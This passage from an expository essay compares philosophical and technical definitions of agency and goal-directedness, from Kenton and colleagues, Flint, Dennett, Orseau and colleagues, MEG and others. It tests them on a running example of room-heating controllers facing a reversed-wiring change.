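A defender of MPC can reply that the planner merely had an outdated model. If an engineer changes the 3 in the model to −3 at the moment of the swap, the planner computes u = −0.8 and the room is at 20 °C ten minutes later. Kenton and colleagues' account allows this reply. They count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed of the change, and their proof that the procedure works assumes that agents can respond to every change in a mechanism.

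However, an engineer could also "inform" the PI controller by reversing the signs of its gains, or the thermostat by swapping its contacts. If this counts as adapting, every controller in the series adapts.

The −3 is a fact about the plant, and the engineer can supply it without knowing which heater setting is best, because the planner works that out. Reversing the PI controller's gains is an instruction, so the engineer has to work out the right response first. The difference is larger when the change is more complicated than a reversal. If the new wiring also doubled the heat pump's strength, the engineer would only have to give the planner the number −6, but someone would have to retune the PI controller. Under a rule that lets the engineer supply facts but not instructions, MPC would count as an agent and PID would not.

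A stricter rule would allow only what the controller can learn from its own measurements. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could learn about the ice this way, over repeated trials. MPC with a fixed model fails this rule. The stricter rule seems better for predicting what will happen in an unattended house, where nobody will edit the model. If an engineer is available to edit it, the system that adapts is the planner and the engineer together.

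*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) distinguishes the world as an agent represents it from the world as it is. In one example, Louis is driving to kill his uncle and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because in his model of the world the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. Under the paper's definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as satisfied with another action guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

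According to its own model, the planner in the rewired room is heating in order to bring the room to 20 °C. Someone who saw only the settings and the temperatures might infer that it was trying to cool the room. Ward and colleagues prove that their subjective and behavioural definitions agree when the agent is robustly optimal, which a planner with an outdated model is not.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition but requires an agent to represent how its actions relate to outcomes, in addition to adapting. The self-tuner does this with its estimate of the heater's strength. Nussbaum's controller adapts but does not meet this condition, because it has only k, which does not represent what a given setting will do.

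### Boundaries and timescales

Kenton and colleagues reached a different verdict on the thermostat when they included its designers. They acknowledge that the choice of variables matters in general, and give an example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the diagram, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out the readings instead.

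Whether a self-tuner counts as adapting also depends on the timescale. An engineer can describe it as one fixed law whose parameters are slow-changing state, and a fixed law does not adapt. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. Round by round, the program only responds to past results. When they merge the rounds and consider only its eventual behavior, its decision rule depends on the rewards each option gives. Treated this way, the self-tuner has one rule for setting power from temperature before the swap and another after it.

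But by the same reasoning, a PI controller counts as an agent when the change is milder. If the heater loses 40% of its strength but the wiring stays the same, the integral term rises from 0.5 to 0.833 and the room returns to 20 °C. Over a few hours, the controller has changed how it maps temperature to power because its actions had a weaker effect. Kenton and colleagues' one-line definition does not specify how different the effects have to be. PID control adapts to a weak heater but fails with a reversed one, so a verdict of "agent" or "not an agent" should include which change was tested.

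Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the point. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal, and they argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. For example, a policy that maps each input to an action adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if adapting means responding differently to the same input. They cite Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to.

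*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection is too strong for the wiring test. Once someone has specified the boundary, the change, the permitted information and the time allowed, different observers can use the same thermometer reading to check whether the room returns to 20 °C. Which of these tests deserves the word "agency" is still a matter of choice.

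### Frozen networks with memory

Kenton and colleagues exclude most trained policies because a policy no longer changes after training. This reason is weaker if the network has a memory, because its response to the current reading can then change with what has happened so far, even though its weights stay fixed.

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) describe a close physical counterpart to the wiring test. They used reinforcement learning to train one network to control about 100,000 randomly generated legged and wheeled robots in simulation, then put it into real robots without retraining. The network receives no description of the robot's body, but it can use a record of up to about 18 seconds of recent movements.

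Researchers locked a four-legged robot's wheels in software while it was rolling, so commands to the wheels no longer had the same effect. The robot switched to walking. When they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling. In another test they locked one knee. The robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds, although its training had included no three-legged robots. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to move by swinging its thighs further.

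The network's memory can also carry over from one attempt to the next. The researchers ran the network on an unstable two-legged robot with no ankle motors. The robot fell on the first attempt, but they kept the record of the fall in the network's memory, and the robot walked stably on the third.

In simulation, the network covered an average of 96% of the distance to a goal on ten robots that were not used in training. A version that received each robot's exact geometry but had a memory of only 64 time steps covered 78%. On a two-legged robot without ankles, the network covered 87% and the short-memory version 7%, and five seconds of practice raised the network's result to 96%. Receiving the exact geometry therefore did not make up for a shorter record of what the robot's movements did, although the two versions differed in both respects.

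The network and the self-tuner both respond to changes in the effects of their own actions without outside help, so it would be inconsistent to count one as an agent and exclude the other because its parameters are called "weights" or "state". One could object that training prepared the network for such changes, by varying the simulated robots' bodies and disturbing them as they moved, and that the adaptation therefore belongs to the training process, as a thermostat's belongs to its designers. But engineers also prepared the self-tuner for a change in the heater, by writing its estimator.

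Researchers call the wider phenomenon in-context reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as solving new tasks without updating any parameters, by conditioning on extra context such as past observations and actions. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), a transformer trained only on random nine-state environments was tested on a small grid with a cliff, where random moves replaced a tenth of its own. After 100 in-context updates, its policy reached the goal in every episode and took on average 0.06 steps more than the optimal 4.50. Its performance matched that of the learning algorithm it had been trained to carry out, so its fixed weights seem to contain a learning procedure rather than a memorised route.

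Language models can also change their behaviour when their context includes past attempts and their rewards. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that the common form of this, which just lists attempts and rewards, is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. After a wiring swap, a model that mostly imitated its record might keep heating because the record was full of successful heating, even as the latest entries showed the room getting colder.

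### Dretske on learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske also made learning central to agency, but for him it matters how a system came to behave as it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the view as three conditions. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment. The system must learn to produce a certain output in that state. It must learn this partly because of the correlation.

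A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and pecking in that state gets the bird food because the pellets are there. According to Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, and what it represents helps explain why the bird pecks.

A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heat. But a designer connected that state to the heater, so the state does not explain the heating in the way Dretske requires. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, also fails Dretske's requirement, because evolution connected its internal state to the colour change.

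Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why learning should count toward agency when design and evolution do not. Butlin finds it unsatisfying to answer only that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. A better answer may be that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement but considers it too weak. An image classifier meets it by learning to produce the label "panda" from internal states that correlate with pandas, yet it pursues no goal. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must produce outputs because of what they make possible later. Reinforcement learning can train a system to do this because it credits an action with the rewards that follow from the states it leads to.

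The thermostat that Q-learning produced plausibly meets Dretske's conditions and Butlin's addition, because the program learned to heat at low readings as a result of the later reward this led to. But it fails the wiring test, because its training is over. An engineer could copy its table into a controller for an identical house, and that second controller would behave the same way without having learned anything. Dretske's account gives a reason to treat the two controllers differently, but if someone swapped the wires in both houses, neither controller would adapt, and both rooms would cool toward −25 °C.

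## Definitions based on behaviour and on the observer's predictions

Dretske's account can distinguish between two controllers that contain the same table, because it depends on how each controller acquired the table. Other definitions use only what a system does, or how well an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it has a goal, regardless of its history or internal structure.

### Purpose as negative feedback

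An early definition of this kind grew out of wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell could reach it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short essay that helped to found cybernetics.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object only through its inputs and outputs. They sort its behaviour with four questions:

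1. Does the object supply the energy for its output? If so, its behaviour is active.
2. Can an observer interpret the active behaviour as directed at some final condition? If so, it is purposeful.
3. Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way? If so, it is feedback behaviour, which they also call teleological.
4. Does the behaviour anticipate where things will be? If so, it is predictive.

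"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes a target-seeking torpedo's behaviour as purposeful but not a clock's, because the clock's hands do not move toward any final condition, even though its designer had a purpose. The paper uses "feedback" to mean negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour, and holds that all purposeful behaviour requires it at some point.

On a strict reading of the classification's first question, a wall thermostat is passive on its own and purposeful only together with its furnace. Behaviour is passive, like the soaring of a bird, if the object only controls energy that stays outside it. The thermostat controls gas that burns in a furnace elsewhere.

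Predictive behaviour comes in orders. An amoeba simply follows a source. A cat shows first-order prediction when it runs toward the place where a mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Applied to the room, with the furnace included, the scheme gives roughly this ranking:

| Controller | Prediction |
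|---|---|
| On-off, PI, or a learned thermostat rule | None |
| Direct adaptive, with the MIT rule | None |
| PID with a derivative term | First order: the path of the error |
| Self-tuning regulator | First order: the room's response |
| MPC with a weather forecast | Second order: the weather and the room's response |
| Lookup table that takes the same forecast as an input | Second order |

This graded series of controllers predates MPC by decades. It has no separate place for learning, so an adaptive controller can rank below a fixed PID. It also ranks controllers by how many paths their behaviour anticipates, not by whether they compare actions, so the table ranks equally with the planner.

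Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purpose is vague and that many other classifications are possible. They keep the concept because of voluntary actions such as drinking, where a person chooses to bring the glass to their mouth but not which muscles to contract. They also compare poorly damped feedback with a disorder of the cerebellum, in which a patient's hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth. The temperature in the example room also swings more and more widely when the proportional gain is above 0.63.

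### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) also starts from behaviour, but drops the requirement for feedback signals. An optimizing system has three features:

- a target set, meaning a small set of configurations toward which it tends to evolve
- a basin of attraction, meaning a larger set of starting configurations from which it does so
- a tendency to keep moving toward the same target set after something disturbs it along the way

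A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so again if someone pushes it. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap isn't one either, because it keeps water molecules in the bottle but does not bring back any that have escaped, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

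Flint applies the definition to whole systems, so the system here must include the thermostat, the heater, the fuel and the room. The target set is the cycle between 19.2 and 20.8 °C, since a repeating cycle can be a target. The basin includes every temperature from 5 to 35 °C. If an open window cools the room to 16 °C, the room is back at 19.6 °C twenty minutes after the window closes.

A thermostat lying on a workbench does not qualify as an optimizing system, because opening and closing its contacts does not bring the air toward 20 °C. Flint thinks the question of which part of a system is "the optimizer" often has no answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

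All the working controllers in the series form optimizing systems with the room, but so does a heater with no controller. If the heater is stuck at half power and it is 5 °C outside, the room goes to 20 °C from any starting temperature. After the open window, the room takes about 200 minutes to come within half a degree of 20 °C.

Flint accepts cases like this and ranks systems by the number of kinds of disturbance they can absorb and the size of those disturbances. The stuck heater recovers from an open window, but in −5 °C weather the room settles at 10 °C instead of 20 °C. A PI controller recovers from both. If the wires are swapped, only an adaptive controller can bring the room to 20 °C.

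A more elaborate controller does not always rank higher. Flint discusses a robot that keeps a ball at the bottom of a valley and notes that adding an intelligent machine also adds new ways for the system to fail. Unlike a bimetallic strip, a planner has memory, and one wrong bit in it may stop the planner from working.

### Objections to Flint's definition

One reader objected that some optimizers take a single step. For example, a program can find the lowest point of a curve by solving for where the slope is zero, without moving gradually toward the answer. Flint called this a fascinating case but questioned whether involving time was a flaw in a definition of optimization.

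The essay's example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It still converges to the right answer if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. The room's one-step formula, u = (20 − 0.9T − 0.5)/3, gives the wrong heater power if someone overwrites an intermediate result. But the controller takes another reading ten minutes later and computes a new power, so the room still recovers. The objection therefore matters much less for a controller in a loop than for a solver on its own.

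Another objection is that an observer could make the basin as large as desired, without changing the target set, by adding imaginary variables to the configurations that return to zero at every step. Flint requires configurations to be physical, which rules out imaginary variables but not a real computer that keeps resetting its memory to zero.

Ordinary physical equilibria raise a similar problem. A metal bar with one hot end evolves toward a uniform temperature, and the unheated room toward 5 °C. Flint considers a universe approaching maximum disorder and argues that nearly all possible arrangements of its particles are already close to that state. The target set is hardly smaller than the basin, so the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. This answer depends on counting arrangements of particles. If we count temperature patterns instead, only one of the many possible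 patterns is uniform.

The heated room will also reach a disordered equilibrium once the fuel runs out. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or specifying how long the tendency has to last.

A later review of the essay argued that the definition leaves out learning, which the reviewer considered essential to agency. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. This requirement is close to the idea that agents adapt when the effects of their actions change. Without it, the reviewer warned, the definition puts spreading bacteria and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI, although they need very different remedies.

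### Changing the target

Flint also considers retargetability, which is whether a tiny physical change could give a system a new target while leaving it equally robust. A ball in a valley has very little retargetability, because moving the lowest point means reshaping the ground. A thermostat is highly retargetable, since turning the dial from 20 to 22 °C changes the target and leaves everything else as it was.

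Tampering with the sensor has the same effect. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, a PI controller brings the reading to 20 °C and the room to 22 °C. One of the essay's readers suggested that agents may be easier to retarget through their sensors than through their actuators. This example supports the suggestion, because weakening the heater by 40% changes how hard a PI controller runs it, but the room still returns to 20 °C. By contrast, the stuck heater has no sensor, and moving its target to 22 °C requires changing its power from 0.5 to 0.567.

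A controller can be retargeted even if it doesn't store its goal separately. The stored table that replaced the half-hour planner has no dial, but a false thermometer reading can retarget it. Starting from 17 °C, the table normally brings the room to 19.9 °C by the time people arrive. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the table brings the room to 21.3 °C.

### The intentional stance and a thermostat's beliefs

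The philosopher Daniel Dennett focused on how an observer predicts a system rather than on the system itself. An observer can predict a thermostat's behaviour from the physics of its metal strip (the physical stance), from what its designer built it to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). In the last case, the observer reasons that the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C, believes it is at 18 °C, and so will turn on the heat. Dennett considered this way of talking justified to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour.

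The AI pioneer John McCarthy applied the idea to thermostats in 1979, partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. He ascribed to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about the weather or who won the Battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

McCarthy conceded that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing these beliefs to it. The beliefs have the modest advantage of applying to thermostats in general, however they measure temperature. McCarthy also preferred the simplest set of beliefs that accounts for the behaviour, and by that standard a stone has no beliefs.

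Ascribing beliefs to a machine can help people repair it. When it was too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The cause was a stuck valve that kept the hot water flowing, so neither thermostat was mistaken. McCarthy noted that a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded.

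The language of belief can describe more about later controllers in the series. A self-tuning regulator can mistakenly believe that the heater's strength is 2.5, and an engineer can find that number in its memory. The planner in the rewired room falsely believes that heating will warm the room, and this belief explains every setting it chooses.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device description specifies how a system reacts to its inputs. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually picks a best action for it. An observer who starts with even odds then computes

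probability of "agent" = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, with each description weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. D is the corresponding probability for the device descriptions.

They tested the formula on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. The scores below are negative logarithms of A and D, so lower is better.

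| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that wandered still counted as an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to reach such a distant balloon at all. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent in that run only when the agent description allowed its goal to change.

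Orseau and colleagues cite Dennett's view that a thermostat is the simplest artifact that can support the intentional stance. They treat it as a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

The formulas give the on-off thermostat almost equal probabilities of being a device and an agent. Suppose an observer records 100 readings while the room alternates between 19.2 and 20.8 °C. Treated as a device, the thermostat faces two situations, below 20 °C and above, with 50 readings in each. An observer with no idea how it will react assigns a probability of 1/51 to 50 identical reactions in one situation, so D is 1/51 × 1/51 = 1/2,601. Treated as an agent, the thermostat has one of 31 equally likely targets, the whole degrees from 5 to 35, and picks the setting that brings the next reading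 closest to its target. Only 20 °C fits the record. If the error rate is unknown, the probability that all 100 choices are the best ones is 1/101, so A is 1/31 × 1/101 = 1/3,131. These values of D and A give a 45% probability that the thermostat is an agent.

But this device description assumes that the observer already knows the 20 °C threshold. If the observer also has to find the threshold among the same 31 temperatures, D falls by a factor of 31 and the probability of "agent" rises to 96%, even though the thermostat is the same. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective, and for simple controllers it depends heavily on the observer's initial assumptions.

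The assumptions matter less for a planner that responds to the temperature, the weather, the price of heat and the time until people arrive. If each has ten possible values, an observer using the device description has to learn the planner's action separately for 10,000 situations. With the agent description, the observer needs only the right cost function to work out the best action for each situation.

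However, this advantage shrinks if the observer considers every possible program as a device, because one such program is "run this planner on this cost function". Describing the planner as a device then adds only the length of the planning program to the description, however complicated the planner's behaviour becomes. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, which greatly weakens this effect.

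### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much a hypothesised goal improves an observer's predictions over random guessing.

For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. For a single decision, this policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). With β at zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. The measure is

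MEG = highest average, over all β, of the sum over decisions of [log(predicted probability of the choice) − log(1/number of options)]

Suppose a mouse goes to a piece of cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is 1 with the cheese and −1 without it. The best β is 0.69, which predicts 80%. The average natural logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has the maximum MEG of 0.69.

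The same calculation works for the room at 17 °C that people will enter in half an hour. The planner compared eight heating sequences and picked the one with the lowest cost, "off, on, on". As β grows, the predicted probability of this sequence approaches 1, compared with 1/8 by chance, so the planner scores log 8, or 2.08. The thermostat's sequence, "on, on, off", has the third-lowest cost. The β that predicts it best, about 0.33, gives it a probability of 0.245, so the thermostat scores log(0.245 × 8) = 0.67. A heater controlled by coin flips scores 0.

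The thermostat does better on a goal that suits it. If people are already in the room and the cost function counts the squared error at all three readings, "on, on, off" is the best sequence and the thermostat scores 2.08. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a set of candidate goals. If the set includes both cost functions, the thermostat and the planner tie on this evidence.

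MEG therefore rates the thermostat more favourably than the calculation of Orseau and colleagues does. MEG compares the goal only with random guessing, whereas their calculation also compares it with a simple rule. A thermostat that always chooses the better of two actions gets the highest possible MEG score for a two-way choice, even though the rule "on below 20 °C" predicts its behaviour just as well.

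MEG scores are also hard to compare between controllers. The maximum for one reading is 0.69 with an on-off heater but 4.6 with a heater that has 101 power levels, because there are more wrong actions to choose from. Easy goals also lower the score. In a grid world with a cliff, widening the goal from one square to two cut the best policy's MEG from 37.8 to 21.4, since more policies would succeed.

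After the swap in the wiring test, a thermostat that can only heat or cool at full power makes the worse choice at every reading. Assuming a goal of 20 °C still predicts those choices perfectly if β is negative, so the thermostat keeps its maximum score while the room cools towards −25 °C. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure scores systematic failure the same as systematic success, and suggest that a minus sign could mark the difference.

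### The planner and its lookup table

Both calculations use only the inputs and outputs, so explicit MPC gets the same score as the planner it replaces wherever the two give the same outputs. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result, using the example of the Go program AlphaGo's policy network, which can play well without any tree search. Describing the network as a device takes a long list of weights, but describing it as an agent takes only "it wants to win at the game of go". Under the definition that requires internal search, explicit MPC is not an optimizer, although the planner it replaces is.

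The scores can differ once the observer changes the problem. When the target rose to 22 °C, only the planner changed its first setting, so assuming the new goal predicts only the planner's behaviour well. MacDermott and colleagues say that relying on one set of conditions is a weakness of their measure, and suggest applying it after deliberate changes like those in Kenton and colleagues' account of agency. They also think that examining a network's internal algorithm might identify its goals more reliably, but consider that research to be at an early stage.

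Another objection is that describing a controller by its goal saves words only when its behaviour would otherwise need a long description. In steady weather, with no limits on the heater, a planner with an infinite horizon can behave exactly like u = 0.5 + 0.216 × (20 − T). That rule contains only three numbers, and a description of the cost function and the room is no shorter. An observer would therefore have little reason to call this controller an agent, even if it ran a long search at every reading.

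MacDermott and colleagues treat their measure as evidence of goal-directedness, but point out that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goals. A low score for behaviour in steady weather is therefore weak evidence about a planner that has not yet had to deal with a price change, a party or a cold night.

### Frames of reference

Whether a system counts as an agent changes with the observer's assumptions, so one response is to include those assumptions in the definition. Abel and colleagues define agency relative to a frame of reference, which is the set of prior choices on which their four conditions (boundary, source of action, goal and adaptation) depend.

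Behaviour alone can never rule out every unwanted description of a system's goal, because a utility function that is zero for every outcome fits any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output can be described as having the goal of giving that output. On a 5 °C day, a heater stuck at half power seems to have the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C. To choose between such descriptions, the observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or, following Dennett, goals that help with prediction.

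The same problem arises in identifying what starts an action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall moves, but the ball starts the movement. In the room, the furnace supplies the heat, the thermostat sends the signal and the household chooses the setting. Which of them starts the action depends on the variables the observer includes.

A list of the agents in the series is therefore incomplete unless it states the frame used. The order of the controllers can also change with the frame. MPC ranks above the thermostat if the criterion is flexible planning, but below it if the criterion is surviving damage to its own parts. Abel and colleagues do not say how to choose a frame, and they leave a formal definition and proof for later work. Their argument shows that a frame must be chosen, but not that all frames are equally good. For example, a frame that counts the stuck heater as an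 agent with a goal leads to wrong predictions as soon as the weather changes.

### A checklist from 2026

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, commits to one demanding frame, intended for personal AI assistants. Ferreira holds that observers infer agency from patterns of behaviour over time, but the minimum requirements are about how a system is organized. It needs at least some of each of five elements:

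- perception of the situation
- intent, meaning commitments that it holds
- "affective-conative inference", meaning a judgement of what matters now in light of those commitments
- constraints on what it may do
- feedback that revises the other four

A system that lacks any one of the five is not an agent. A system that has all five is a delegated agent if someone holds a revocable authorization over what it does on their behalf, and an autonomous agent otherwise.

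A thermostat works for a household that can switch it off, but that is not enough to make it an agent under this checklist. It has a sensor, a setpoint and limits on how often it may start the furnace. It probably fails to judge what matters now, since it responds to every cold reading the same way, whether or not anyone is home.

PID and self-tuning controllers seem to fail for the same reason. The Neurothermostat comes closer, because it counted discomfort only when someone was likely to be home and weighed it against the price of gas. Whether that is enough depends on how much of an element is needed to count as "in part". A trained policy could pass or fail depending on what it had learned.

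Ferreira credits the 1943 essay with showing how a machine can have a purpose, but argues that feedback explains only how a system pursues a target once the target is active, not how it decides which of several commitments should become active, or whether to act, ask or wait. These questions do not arise in the room example, because someone has already set the target to 20 °C.
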